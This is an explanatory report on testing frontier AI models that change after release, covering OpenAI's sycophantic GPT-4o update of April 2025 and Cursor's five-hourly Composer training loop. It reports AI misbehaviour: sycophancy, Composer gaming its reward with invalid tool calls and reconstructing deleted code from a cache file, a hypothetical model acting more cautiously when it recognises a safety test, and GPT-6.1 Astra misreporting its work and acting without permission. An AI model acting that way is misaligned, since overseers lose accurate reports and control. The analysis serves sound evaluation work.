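# Where to verify frontier AI models that are updated continuously

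## What the release gate tests, and what changes after it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 or the Grok models from Elon Musk's AI company. Before releasing one to the public, its developer usually tests it for dangerous abilities and bad behavior, and government institutes sometimes run their own tests. The release gate is the point where the model must pass these checks, and most verification of frontier models happens there. Developers keep changing a model after its release, in some products every week. They train it further, rewrite its instructions and rebuild the software around it, so the test results can soon be for a version that nobody uses any more.

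A model's weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training starts with one very large run on general data. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's answers and adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment. Developers release only a few of the many checkpoints they save.

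### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

A developer usually trains a model, stops training and freezes the weights, evaluates the frozen checkpoint, and then deploys it. The evaluation may be full or light. Experts may spend weeks on a full assessment of severe risks, for example testing whether the model would give real help to someone building a biological weapon. A light evaluation is an automated test suite that is practical to run on every change.

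The freeze is easy to overlook, but the rest of the sequence depends on it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains why. A government institute receives a model M from its developer, tests it and writes a report. The developer then releases M or holds it back. The report is useful to users because the M in the product is the same M that the institute tested. Nothing that users type changes its weights. When a chatbot recalls someone's name from last week, it is reading the name from stored text that the software supplies along with the new question.

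Under this arrangement an evaluation holds until the developer ships the next version, and then it is time to evaluate again.

### Learning in use

The essay raises concerns about continual learning, in which a model's weights change while it serves users. Its running example is an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware and has limited skill at exploiting software flaws, so it passes and is released. It then learns from every suggestion that users accept, reject or correct.

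Over six months, CodeBot's behaviour could drift from its test results in several ways. It could get better at exploiting vulnerabilities because security researchers discuss them with it for legitimate reasons. It could also refuse less often without anyone having attacked it, because users push back on refusals, most of them are honest professionals, and the training signal rewards giving way. Finally, it might learn to recognise the formal, systematic style of a safety test and behave more cautiously there than elsewhere. In each case, the evaluation report would describe a model that no longer exists. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says such an evaluation has a half-life.

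The mechanism is the strongest part of the argument. Neural networks tend to overwrite old learning with new, and whatever makes a model refuse a harmful request is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so nothing protects the safety training from later updates. The half-life is only a metaphor so far, because the essay contains no measurement of how fast a real model drifts.

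The initiative warns that under continuous testing, a system that learns from its inputs will also learn from the test questions, and may get better at passing tests without getting safer. A developer could probably avoid that by testing a copy with learning switched off, but the result would hold only for the moment of copying. The essay's other suggestions include limits on how far a model may drift before a new evaluation starts automatically, logs of what it learned, and tools that check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact. The initiative concedes that none of these is fully developed.

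So far, planned updates in discrete steps are the norm. OpenAI's chat-latest gives outside programmers the model currently used in ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced it on 28 May 2026, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records replacements on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November, which makes five versions in six months. Musk's company SpaceXSI (called SpaceXAI in the summer) also updates in steps. Its *Release Notes* (2026) list Grok 4.5 on 8 July, Grok 4.6 on 12 August and Grok 4.7 on 21 September.

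Learning in use is much rarer. In January the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was probably some way off. The closest real example is Composer, a model from Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company adjusts all the model's weights using live users' reactions and ships a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. This is still less continuous than CodeBot, because each checkpoint must pass an automated test before release and stays fixed while it is in service. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI, a frontier developer, had acquired Cursor by July. SpaceXAI still releases its own model, Grok, in numbered versions.

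### What else changes besides the weights

People use a model in its deployed configuration, meaning the weights and everything else that determines its behaviour in use. The essay treats a frozen model as a fixed object, which is right for the weights but not necessarily for the rest of the configuration. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced models, calls for them to take account of the software around a model and the computing power it can draw on, partly because both can affect how well safeguards work.

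| Part | What it does | Who can change it | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | The developer, and customers where the developer sells fine-tuning | Every few weeks in many products, every few hours at the extreme |
| System prompt | Instructs the model before the user's first message | The operator: the developer in its own app, a business customer in its own product | At will, since an edit needs no training |
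| Scaffold | Gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act | The developer and its customers | Weekly at times, and even in the middle of a session |
| Filters | Screen requests and answers, and can stop a conversation | Mostly the developer; customers control some settings | Irregularly, whenever the developer adds or adjusts one |
| Inference compute | Sets how much computation goes into an answer | The developer sets the range and the default; customers choose within it | With every request |
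| Serving software | Converts requests into a form the model can process and runs it on the hardware | The developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model | At any time, often unseen from outside |

The software that serves a model can change what the model is able to do. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Three days later, it fixed a bug in how its systems encoded images, which had made both models worse at understanding pictures. Image tests run before the fix had measured the models with the bug, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

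Default settings matter too, because many customers never change them. On 28 August SpaceXSI changed the default quality setting of an image model from medium to automatic, which at that time meant low for newly generated images. Customers who had left the setting blank went from medium to low quality on new images without changing their code. With text models, the customer often decides how much computation the model uses. Since September, for example, OpenAI has let users of GPT-6 Astra change the model's reasoning effort partway through a conversation.

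The same model name can refer to different models over time. A customer can usually ask for a dated version of a model, called a snapshot, and keep getting that version. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* page explains what snapshots are for but lists no dated ones, so anyone who uses chat-latest gets whatever is current. The software developer Willison (2025) called an earlier OpenAI product of this type risky to build on because it tended to change without warning. When SpaceXSI retired an image model on 2 November, it began answering requests for the old name with a newer model at its low setting.

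### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

Changes to an AI system can affect its capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. A change in capability alters what the system can do. On 29 September, for example, OpenAI gave agents built on its platform a web browser, which let them complete tasks on websites. A change in behaviour alters what the system tends to do with the abilities it has, as when CodeBot starts to give in to users who argue. A change in safeguards alters the measures meant to prevent harm from the model. The release of GPT-6 Astra added a monitor that looks for signs of misalignment while an agent works and can halt the conversation for review.

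The boundaries are not clean. A trained refusal is a piece of behaviour, and developers also count on it as a safeguard.

A model can become more capable after its release test even if its weights stay frozen. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, cites better prompts, better scaffolds and access to tools as ways this happens. OpenAI's policy, which METR quotes, treats the result of any one-time attempt to draw out a model's full abilities as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use.

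Company policies, as METR recorded them in December 2025, focus mainly on capability. Google DeepMind committed to reassessing a later version of a model if it had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Amazon committed to do so for major updates that could enhance a model's underlying capabilities. OpenAI also included significant changes in how it deploys an existing model, such as new features that make the old report no longer apply. A model that becomes more compliant or more reckless without becoming more capable would not seem to trigger reassessment under the first two policies.

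### Twenty business days

Under the European Commission's code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for a full assessment of most kinds of severe risk, with most methods of evaluation. Evaluators need that time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results.

Twenty business days are four working weeks, or 28 days on the calendar. A product with weekly updates changes four times in that period. For a product that changes every five hours the sum is

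28 days × 24 hours ÷ 5 hours ≈ 134 checkpoints.

That is an upper limit, because it assumes that Cursor's loop runs day and night at top speed. The weekly figure doesn't depend on that assumption. Suppose an evaluator had begun a full assessment of OpenAI's Agents API, a ready-made scaffold for customers' agents, on Monday 5 October 2026. The twentieth business day would have been Friday 30 October. Over that period, OpenAI logged changes on the 9th, 16th, 23rd and 30th. The first only made agents start faster. Later ones added skills for making spreadsheets and presentations, let agents schedule their own follow-up work, and changed how the scaffold condenses a long conversation to fit the model's memory.

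Numbered releases leave more time for assessment. The gaps between the three Grok versions were 35 and 40 days, and those between versions of chat-latest ranged from 27 to 62 days. A developer can also spend longer on an assessment than the gap between releases by assessing several candidates in parallel and releasing each one four weeks late. With weekly updates, four full assessments would be under way at any moment, which is expensive but imaginable, whereas updates every five hours would require about 134, each needing people with rare expertise.

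Most small updates presumably don't need a full assessment, and the European code lets developers reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that still apply. Someone still has to decide which updates are small and track the combined effect of many small ones.

### Where a check could go

Verification traditionally happens before release, on the checkpoint that the developer intends to ship. It can also happen at each change, either as a light evaluation every time or as a fuller one when the change meets a stated condition, known as a trigger. Some companies test on a schedule. In METR's comparison, Microsoft reassesses its most capable models at least every six months, and the Korean company Naver aims for every quarter. Checks can continue during live use, through incident reports and monitoring of real conversations. An auditor can also examine the developer's process for testing, approving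 and reversing updates, regardless of which version is running.

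## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a staged rollout that missed the fault

In April 2025 OpenAI put an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, through automated tests, expert checks and a trial on real users, but still released a faulty model to everyone. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them when it should not have. It also encouraged anger, doubts and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) is the main source for what happened.

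OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It then monitored usage and feedback for two days. Complaints came in straight away. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), mentions a user who jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told by ChatGPT that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI edited the system prompt, which was a quick remedy, although such edits can cause faults of their own. On Monday, the company began returning all users to an earlier version. This rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. On Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users had the old model back and paying users were to get it later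 that day.

### How OpenAI reviewed the update

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024. For each update, its engineers tested many small training adjustments separately, combined them into a single model and then reviewed that model.

The review had several parts. Offline evaluations, which are automated tests on stored questions, covered maths, coding, conversation and personality. In spot checks, which staff called "vibe checks", experienced employees talked with the model to see whether it felt right. Safety evaluations mainly tested for direct harm by malicious users, and a bad result could block the launch. OpenAI was also working on tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users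 and compared their reactions with those of users on the old one.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, describe how these layers worked in April. Engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. In the A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back the next day after using it. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and said it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised people extravagantly, but OpenAI released it.

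The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the newspaper that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, testers had doubts and OpenAI overruled them because the numbers were good.

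Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considered this the biggest mistake. He may be right, but the mistake is easier to see in hindsight. A company that held back every update because a few employees felt uneasy would release very little. OpenAI had earlier failed to include a test for sycophancy in its release process, so the testers had no score to set against the good ones. The risk was already familiar. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, had a whole section against sycophancy. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

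### Changes that looked good alone

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new way of learning from users' feedback. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

In reinforcement learning, an answer's score is a weighted total of several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and user approval. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

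As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a flattering answer scores 10 points less than an honest one on the primary signal, and that three new signals each favor the flattering answer by 4 points. With any one of them added, the flattering answer is still 6 points behind, and with any two it is 2 points behind, so training continues to discourage flattery. With all three it is 2 points ahead, and training starts to encourage flattery. Engineers who tested the signals one at a time or in pairs would not see the reversal. The real case was more complicated because some of the changes were not reward signals. Memory, for example, gives the model more information about the user, and OpenAI found that this sometimes made sycophancy worse.

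Testing every combination of changes soon becomes impractical, since ten optional changes can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different models. A developer can instead test the one combination it plans to release, and remove changes if that model fails. Interaction between the changes explains how the fault arose. OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch but missed the fault because none of the evaluations measured sycophancy.

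### What canaries and A/B tests can detect

A staged rollout gives a new version to growing shares of users, with a chance to stop at each stage. The first small share is called the canary. Typically, software picks perhaps 1% of accounts at random and sends their requests to the new version. Engineers compare this group's crashes, delays, complaints and safety flags with everyone else's. If a figure crosses a preset limit, the canary accounts go back to the old version. Otherwise the share grows to perhaps 5%, then 25%, and eventually everyone.

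An A/B test uses the same kind of random split, usually to find out which of two versions is better. Because each user's version is chosen at random, the two groups should be alike in every other way. If they then differ by more than chance would normally produce, the version is probably the reason.

Each stage of a rollout has to last long enough for a problem to appear and for someone to notice it. OpenAI went from the first stage to the last in two days, then monitored the update for two more days when all users already had it.

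How many users a test needs depends on the question. Suppose first that a developer checks n conversations with a new version and finds no case of some harm. If the harm occurs at a true rate p, and the conversations are independent of each other, the probability of seeing no case is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this probability 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for a small p gives

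p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean conversations, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million conversations, and a checker has to review all of them and recognise the harm every time. If the checker misses half of all cases, the number doubles to six million. Several conversations with the same person are not fully independent, so they count for less than the same number with different people.

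Even a harm that occurs in one in a million conversations would happen often in a product as large as ChatGPT. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident, reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If each user had just one conversation a week, the harm would occur 500 times a week.

In practice the limit is higher than the rule of three suggests. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI searched about 700,000 ChatGPT replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. The rule of three would put the limit at about four in a million. They set it at about 29 in a million because they assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only after ten occurrences, and allowed for up to ten new behaviours at once.

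The second kind of question is whether an update makes an existing problem more common. Let p₁ be the rate with the old version and p₂ the rate with the new one. The number of users needed in each group, or arm, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, which means accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are really the same. The 0.84 comes from asking for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. For a rise from 1.0% to 1.1%, the square of the difference is 0.001² = 0.000001, and so

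n ≈ 7.85 × 0.0208 ÷ 0.000001 ≈ 163,000 users per arm.

The difference is squared, so small changes are expensive to detect and large ones are cheap.

| Rate with the old version | Rate with the new version | Users needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 1.0% | 1.1% | about 163,000 |
| 0.07% | 0.077% | about 2.4 million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | about 23.5 million |

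These figures are for a single measurement. A company that tracks 100 measurements at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms from an update that changes nothing. To avoid that, it has to require stronger evidence, which takes more users.

OpenAI had enough users to test the April 2025 update for sycophancy. Two arms of 163,000 people each would have been less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time. The sycophancy was also common enough for people to notice it within hours or days, so a few thousand conversations would probably have been enough to measure it.

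### Faults that a larger sample won't reveal

A test can only find a rise in something that somebody measures. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the spring of 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. When the company did look, after August, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be about 560,000 people. Detecting a 10% rise from that rate takes about 2.4 million users per arm (see the table's third row). ChatGPT had easily enough users for OpenAI to run such a test in April, if it had had a way to measure these signs.

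An average can also hide a fault in one part of a product. Willison's *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”* quotes an Anthropic analysis of conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. If 2% of the conversations were about spirituality, a doubling of the sycophancy rate in that group from 19% to 38% would raise the overall rate by less than 0.4 percentage points. A larger sample does help here, if someone breaks the results down by topic.

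Harms that users enjoy are harder to catch in an A/B test, because they improve the results. HH won its test partly because people came back to it more often, and testing it on ten times as many users would only have made that result more statistically certain. OpenAI had reason to be cautious about using return visits as a measure. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more, but either way, frequent return is poor evidence that a model is good for someone.

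Some harms take longer to appear than a test lasts. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up, for example, records how someone feels about one answer. A week-long trial cannot detect a dependence on the chatbot that takes two months to develop, however many people take part.

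A canary misses rare misuse for another reason. The arithmetic above assumes that the test conversations are a representative sample of later ones, but someone who wants help with a cyberattack may try hundreds of phrasings until one works, and may start only after the canary has ended. Three million innocent conversations provide almost no evidence about what he will find. Developers have to look for this kind of failure deliberately, with expert testers who play the attacker, and OpenAI's safety evaluations were meant to do that.

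A rollback changes the model but can't undo what people did on its advice or take back dangerous information that somebody has already copied. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The cases were spread over several months, so the April update, which was live for about five days, can explain few of them.

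The rollback also restored a version with a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote publicly at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI still made GG the default again because it did not want to lose the gains GG had brought in maths, science and coding.

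### What live use found

Still, there is a good argument for relying on live use. None of OpenAI's checks before release stopped the update, but ordinary users identified the problem within three days. OpenAI drew the same lesson, writing that its tests would not catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone.

The argument holds for faults that are sudden and easy to see. HH's flattery was so crude that people shared examples as jokes. GG had been live since 27 March, four weeks before the April update, and its milder sycophancy did not lead to a rollback. An early sign came in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of odd emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The company took note but acted only after it had released a much worse version.

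Live checks can catch a fault without public complaints if the company measures the right thing. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, and a test of length alone would have missed this side effect. Users still had the faulty version for several days, and whether that delay is acceptable depends on the fault.

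### What OpenAI changed

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give spot checks more weight and, in some cases, add a phase in which volunteers would try a model before release. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

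The promise about announcements is the easiest to check, and OpenAI has kept about half of it. In August 2024, it jokingly described a GPT-4o update as "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and said it could not yet explain exactly how the answers differed. Its notes for the April 2025 update mentioned subtle changes that made the model "more proactive", but did not mention the new feedback signal. Later notes are more specific. In March 2026, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant just to reduce teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". Known limitations are much rarer in the notes. OpenAI listed some for a voice update in June 2025, but none for the updates to its Instant models in February, March and May 2026.

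OpenAI can't announce a change it doesn't know it has made. On 10 January 2026, it reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on an answer in two settings and accidentally did the same in a third. It corrected the mistake on 4 February.

The company's tests before release have improved. Williams and colleagues describe a method that offers some of the advantages of a canary before launch. They take real conversations with the previous model, cut each off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counts several kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and the researchers forecast how often each will occur in live use. Across three releases, the real rate of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The forecasts got the direction of the change right in 12 of them, compared with 7 for an older set of difficult prompts.

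The forecasts were poor for emotional reliance on the model, a category that would matter in a repeat of April 2025. For GPT-5.4 the researchers forecast 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies, slightly fewer than with the previous model. The actual figure was 32.1, about two and a half times the previous rate. This may be partly because the simulation covers only one reply at a time, although early experiments with longer simulations did not improve the forecasts much. Across all 20 categories, which did not include sycophancy, the forecasts did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change.

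Outsiders also doubted the company's later promises. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set out a five-step process for reducing harm to vulnerable users, which began with defining and measuring the problem. Georgetown Law (2025) responded that this left questions open for parents, policymakers and mental health professionals. The commercial pressure behind the April decision also continued. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, flattered people less and pushed back more against delusions. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

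The best evidence that OpenAI changed its practice came in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but wasn't always honest about what it had done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Deception therefore helped to stop a launch, whereas in April 2025 OpenAI had mostly used its deception tests to track progress.

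The decision was probably easier than the one about HH. Customers who let a model operate their computers don't want it to lie about its work or act without permission, so commercial and safety reasons both supported the decision. The promise would be harder to keep with a model that people like too much.

OpenAI also stages its largest releases differently now. After delaying GPT-6 Astra for more safety testing, it released the model on 3 September 2026, first to a limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), while the strongest hacking abilities stayed with a small group of trusted testers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains that the first stage was meant to let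 businesses fix their vulnerabilities before more people had the model.

This kind of staging keeps a powerful model away from most potential attackers while defenders prepare, which is protection an ordinary canary release can't provide. It is less useful for finding a fault like the one in April 2025. The first organisations to get access were not a random sample of users, and companies looking for security flaws are unlikely to notice how the model treats a lonely person who talks to it every night.

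## Cursor's Composer: an automated test every five hours

The faulty GPT-4o update was live for about five days. At full speed, Cursor's training loop for its coding model, Composer, would produce 24 checkpoints in that time. People can't review models that fast, so Cursor relies on automated tests to decide whether to release each checkpoint.

Composer is an agent for programmers that can read and edit a software project's files, run commands and search the web. Cursor built Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, mostly on code (Cursor, *Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). Jackson and colleagues published their account of the live training loop in March 2026. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company, and Bonifacic reported on 30 November that the product had been renamed Grok Build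 (*Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

### From a user's reaction to a new checkpoint

Most of Composer's training takes place in simulated coding environments. These copy a programmer's computer quite well but are much worse at copying the programmer, who directs the agent and judges its work. Live training avoids this problem by using real people. Cursor had already tried it on Tab, a smaller tool that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trained it on which suggestions people accepted or rejected and released new versions throughout the day.

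For Composer, the loop works as follows:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.
2. Software in the editor records how they respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from these sessions.
3. Cursor's systems turn the responses into rewards. Part of the reward depends on the edits that the model makes.
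4. The training software calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and produces a new checkpoint.
5. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including one called CursorBench, to look for significant regressions, meaning results that have become clearly worse.
6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and the loop starts again.

One round takes about five hours. Rounds are this short because the training works best on reactions to the same checkpoint that it is adjusting. Using reactions to an older version raises the risk that the model will carry a rewarded behaviour past the point where it helps anyone. If Cursor held every checkpoint back for a four-week assessment, it would have to either train on reactions to older versions or update the model only about 13 times a year instead of 1,750.

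In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the number of agent edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error. The gains are modest, but they can accumulate in a loop that runs several times a day.

An edit that someone keeps is probably better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up, since the person goes on to use the code. But Composer's users typically respond within an hour. If someone finds a security hole in the code a month later, the model will already have received the reward.

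### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer learned to exploit faults in its reward, which researchers call reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases.

The first involved tool calls, the structured commands the model uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a bad score for them. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and counting them as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the problem.

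In the second case, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Suppose that a good edit earns 1 point, a bad edit costs 1 point and a question scores 0. These numbers are invented. If an edit has probability p of being good, its average score is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

On a task where p is 30%, editing scores −0.4 on average, so asking a question is better. Asking is often sensible, and Cursor wants Composer to do it when a request is ambiguous. In this example, the model would still edit whenever it was more likely than not to succeed. But Cursor's real reward had a quirk that kept favouring questions, and the share of responses with edits dropped sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

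Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and react badly when it isn't, so each attempted hack works like a bug report. Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model.

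This holds for faults that annoy users. A programmer soon notices an agent that keeps asking questions instead of writing code. But a user who asks for malware and gets it will be satisfied, as will one who gets working code with a hidden vulnerability. Live feedback would reward both responses, much as the thumbs-up button helped reward flattery in GPT-4o.

Later versions cheated in ways that automated tests alone would have counted as successes. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which the agent must rebuild a feature missing from a program, and tests check whether the feature works. In one task, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what a deleted function had looked like. In another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found these cases with AI monitoring agents.

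### The checks before a checkpoint goes out

The tasks in CursorBench come from coding sessions by Cursor's engineers. In one, the agent receives a short complaint that a job reported failure even though its second and third attempts had succeeded. It has to find the cause in the code and the server logs, which also contain irrelevant warnings. The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public tests, and has a much shorter description than the tasks in those tests. Cursor also measures code quality, efficiency and how the agent interacts with the user, and has a separate test for ambiguous requests.

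TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents* reports that Cursor supplements the benchmark with controlled experiments on live users, because a high automated score doesn't always mean that programmers are satisfied.

Jackson and colleagues mention no tests for severe misuse, such as whether a new checkpoint would write malware or help someone break into a network. They also don't say how large a drop counts as significant, whether a checkpoint goes to a small share of users first, or whether anyone outside the company sees the results. Cursor may do some of this without publishing it, but outsiders have little evidence to judge by. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, republishes CursorBench scores but takes them from Cursor's own leaderboard.

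The company discloses more about its numbered releases. The model card for Grok 4.6 from SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, covers cyberattacks, biology, attempts to get around the safeguards, and mental health. Unless the card states otherwise, the results are for the final checkpoint that users received. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* also mentions extensive testing by third parties after release.

Composer may need less scrutiny because it specialises in coding, each update is small, and anyone who wants to misuse the underlying model can download Kimi K2.5. But Composer has become very good at coding, and skill at finding bugs is also useful for attacking software. In July 2026, Cursor's leaderboard gave Composer 2.5 a score of 63.2%, almost the same as the 63.8% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting. An automated set of a few hundred harmful coding requests should also fit easily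 into a five-hour loop, so the short cycle is a poor reason to leave it out.

### Small losses that add up

Jackson and colleagues say the test is meant to make sure that the new version isn't worse than the previous one. They don't mention comparing it with versions before that. If each version is compared only with the one before it, a model can get much worse over many updates without ever failing the test.

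Suppose that a developer allows each version to score up to 0.5 points below its predecessor. A week has 168 hours, enough for about 34 versions at five hours each, so the model could lose

34 × 0.5 = 17 points

in a week while passing every test. A model that started at 63 would end at 46.

The developer can prevent this by comparing each new version with a fixed reference version, ideally one that has had a full assessment. If the reference scored 63, every later version has to score at least 62.5.

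The 17 points assume the worst case, in which every step goes the same way. If each step were equally likely to go up or down, the typical change after 34 steps would be about √34 × 0.5 ≈ 3 points. Training also pushes up the qualities it rewards, so Composer's coding score is unlikely to fall this way. The risk is greater for qualities that the reward ignores or works against, such as refusals in the CodeBot example.

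No test of a reasonable size can enforce a limit of half a point. Cursor warns that small differences in CursorBench scores may not be statistically meaningful. Detecting a drop from 63.2% to 62.7% takes about 146,000 tasks per version, by the same formula as for A/B tests. Composer 2.5 costs about $0.55 a task, so testing one checkpoint would cost about $80,000. Giving both versions the same tasks makes the comparison more precise. If their results differ on only one task in ten, about 31,000 tasks would be enough, at a cost of roughly $17,000.

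A suite of 500 tasks would cost $275 per checkpoint, but a drop would have to reach about five points to be distinguishable from chance. If each version were half a point worse than the last, a test that compared it only with its predecessor would almost always pass it. With a fixed reference, the gap would grow with each version while the noise stayed the same. After ten versions, or about two days, the model would be five points below the reference, and each new checkpoint would have at least an even chance of failing.

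If versions are compared only with a fixed reference, a model that improves to 70 can then fall back to 62.5 without breaking the rule. A developer can instead compare each version with both the reference and its predecessor, and choose a newer reference whenever a later version has passed a full assessment. For dangerous abilities, the limit has to apply to increases, so that a large rise in hacking skill also triggers an assessment. Composer 2 scored 52.2% on the leaderboard where Composer 2.5 scored 63.2%, and an 11-point gain is a good reason to test again for misuse.

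### Thirty-four tests a week

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Suppose that the developer blocks a checkpoint whenever its score is significantly lower at the 5% level. If no checkpoint is really worse, each still has a 5% chance of failing, and the chance of at least one false alarm in a week is

1 − 0.95³⁴ ≈ 83%.

The tests would produce an average of 1.7 false alarms a week. The 83% figure assumes that the tests are independent. Checkpoints that share tasks and a reference version tend to fail together, which makes a week with no alarms more likely but doesn't change the average.

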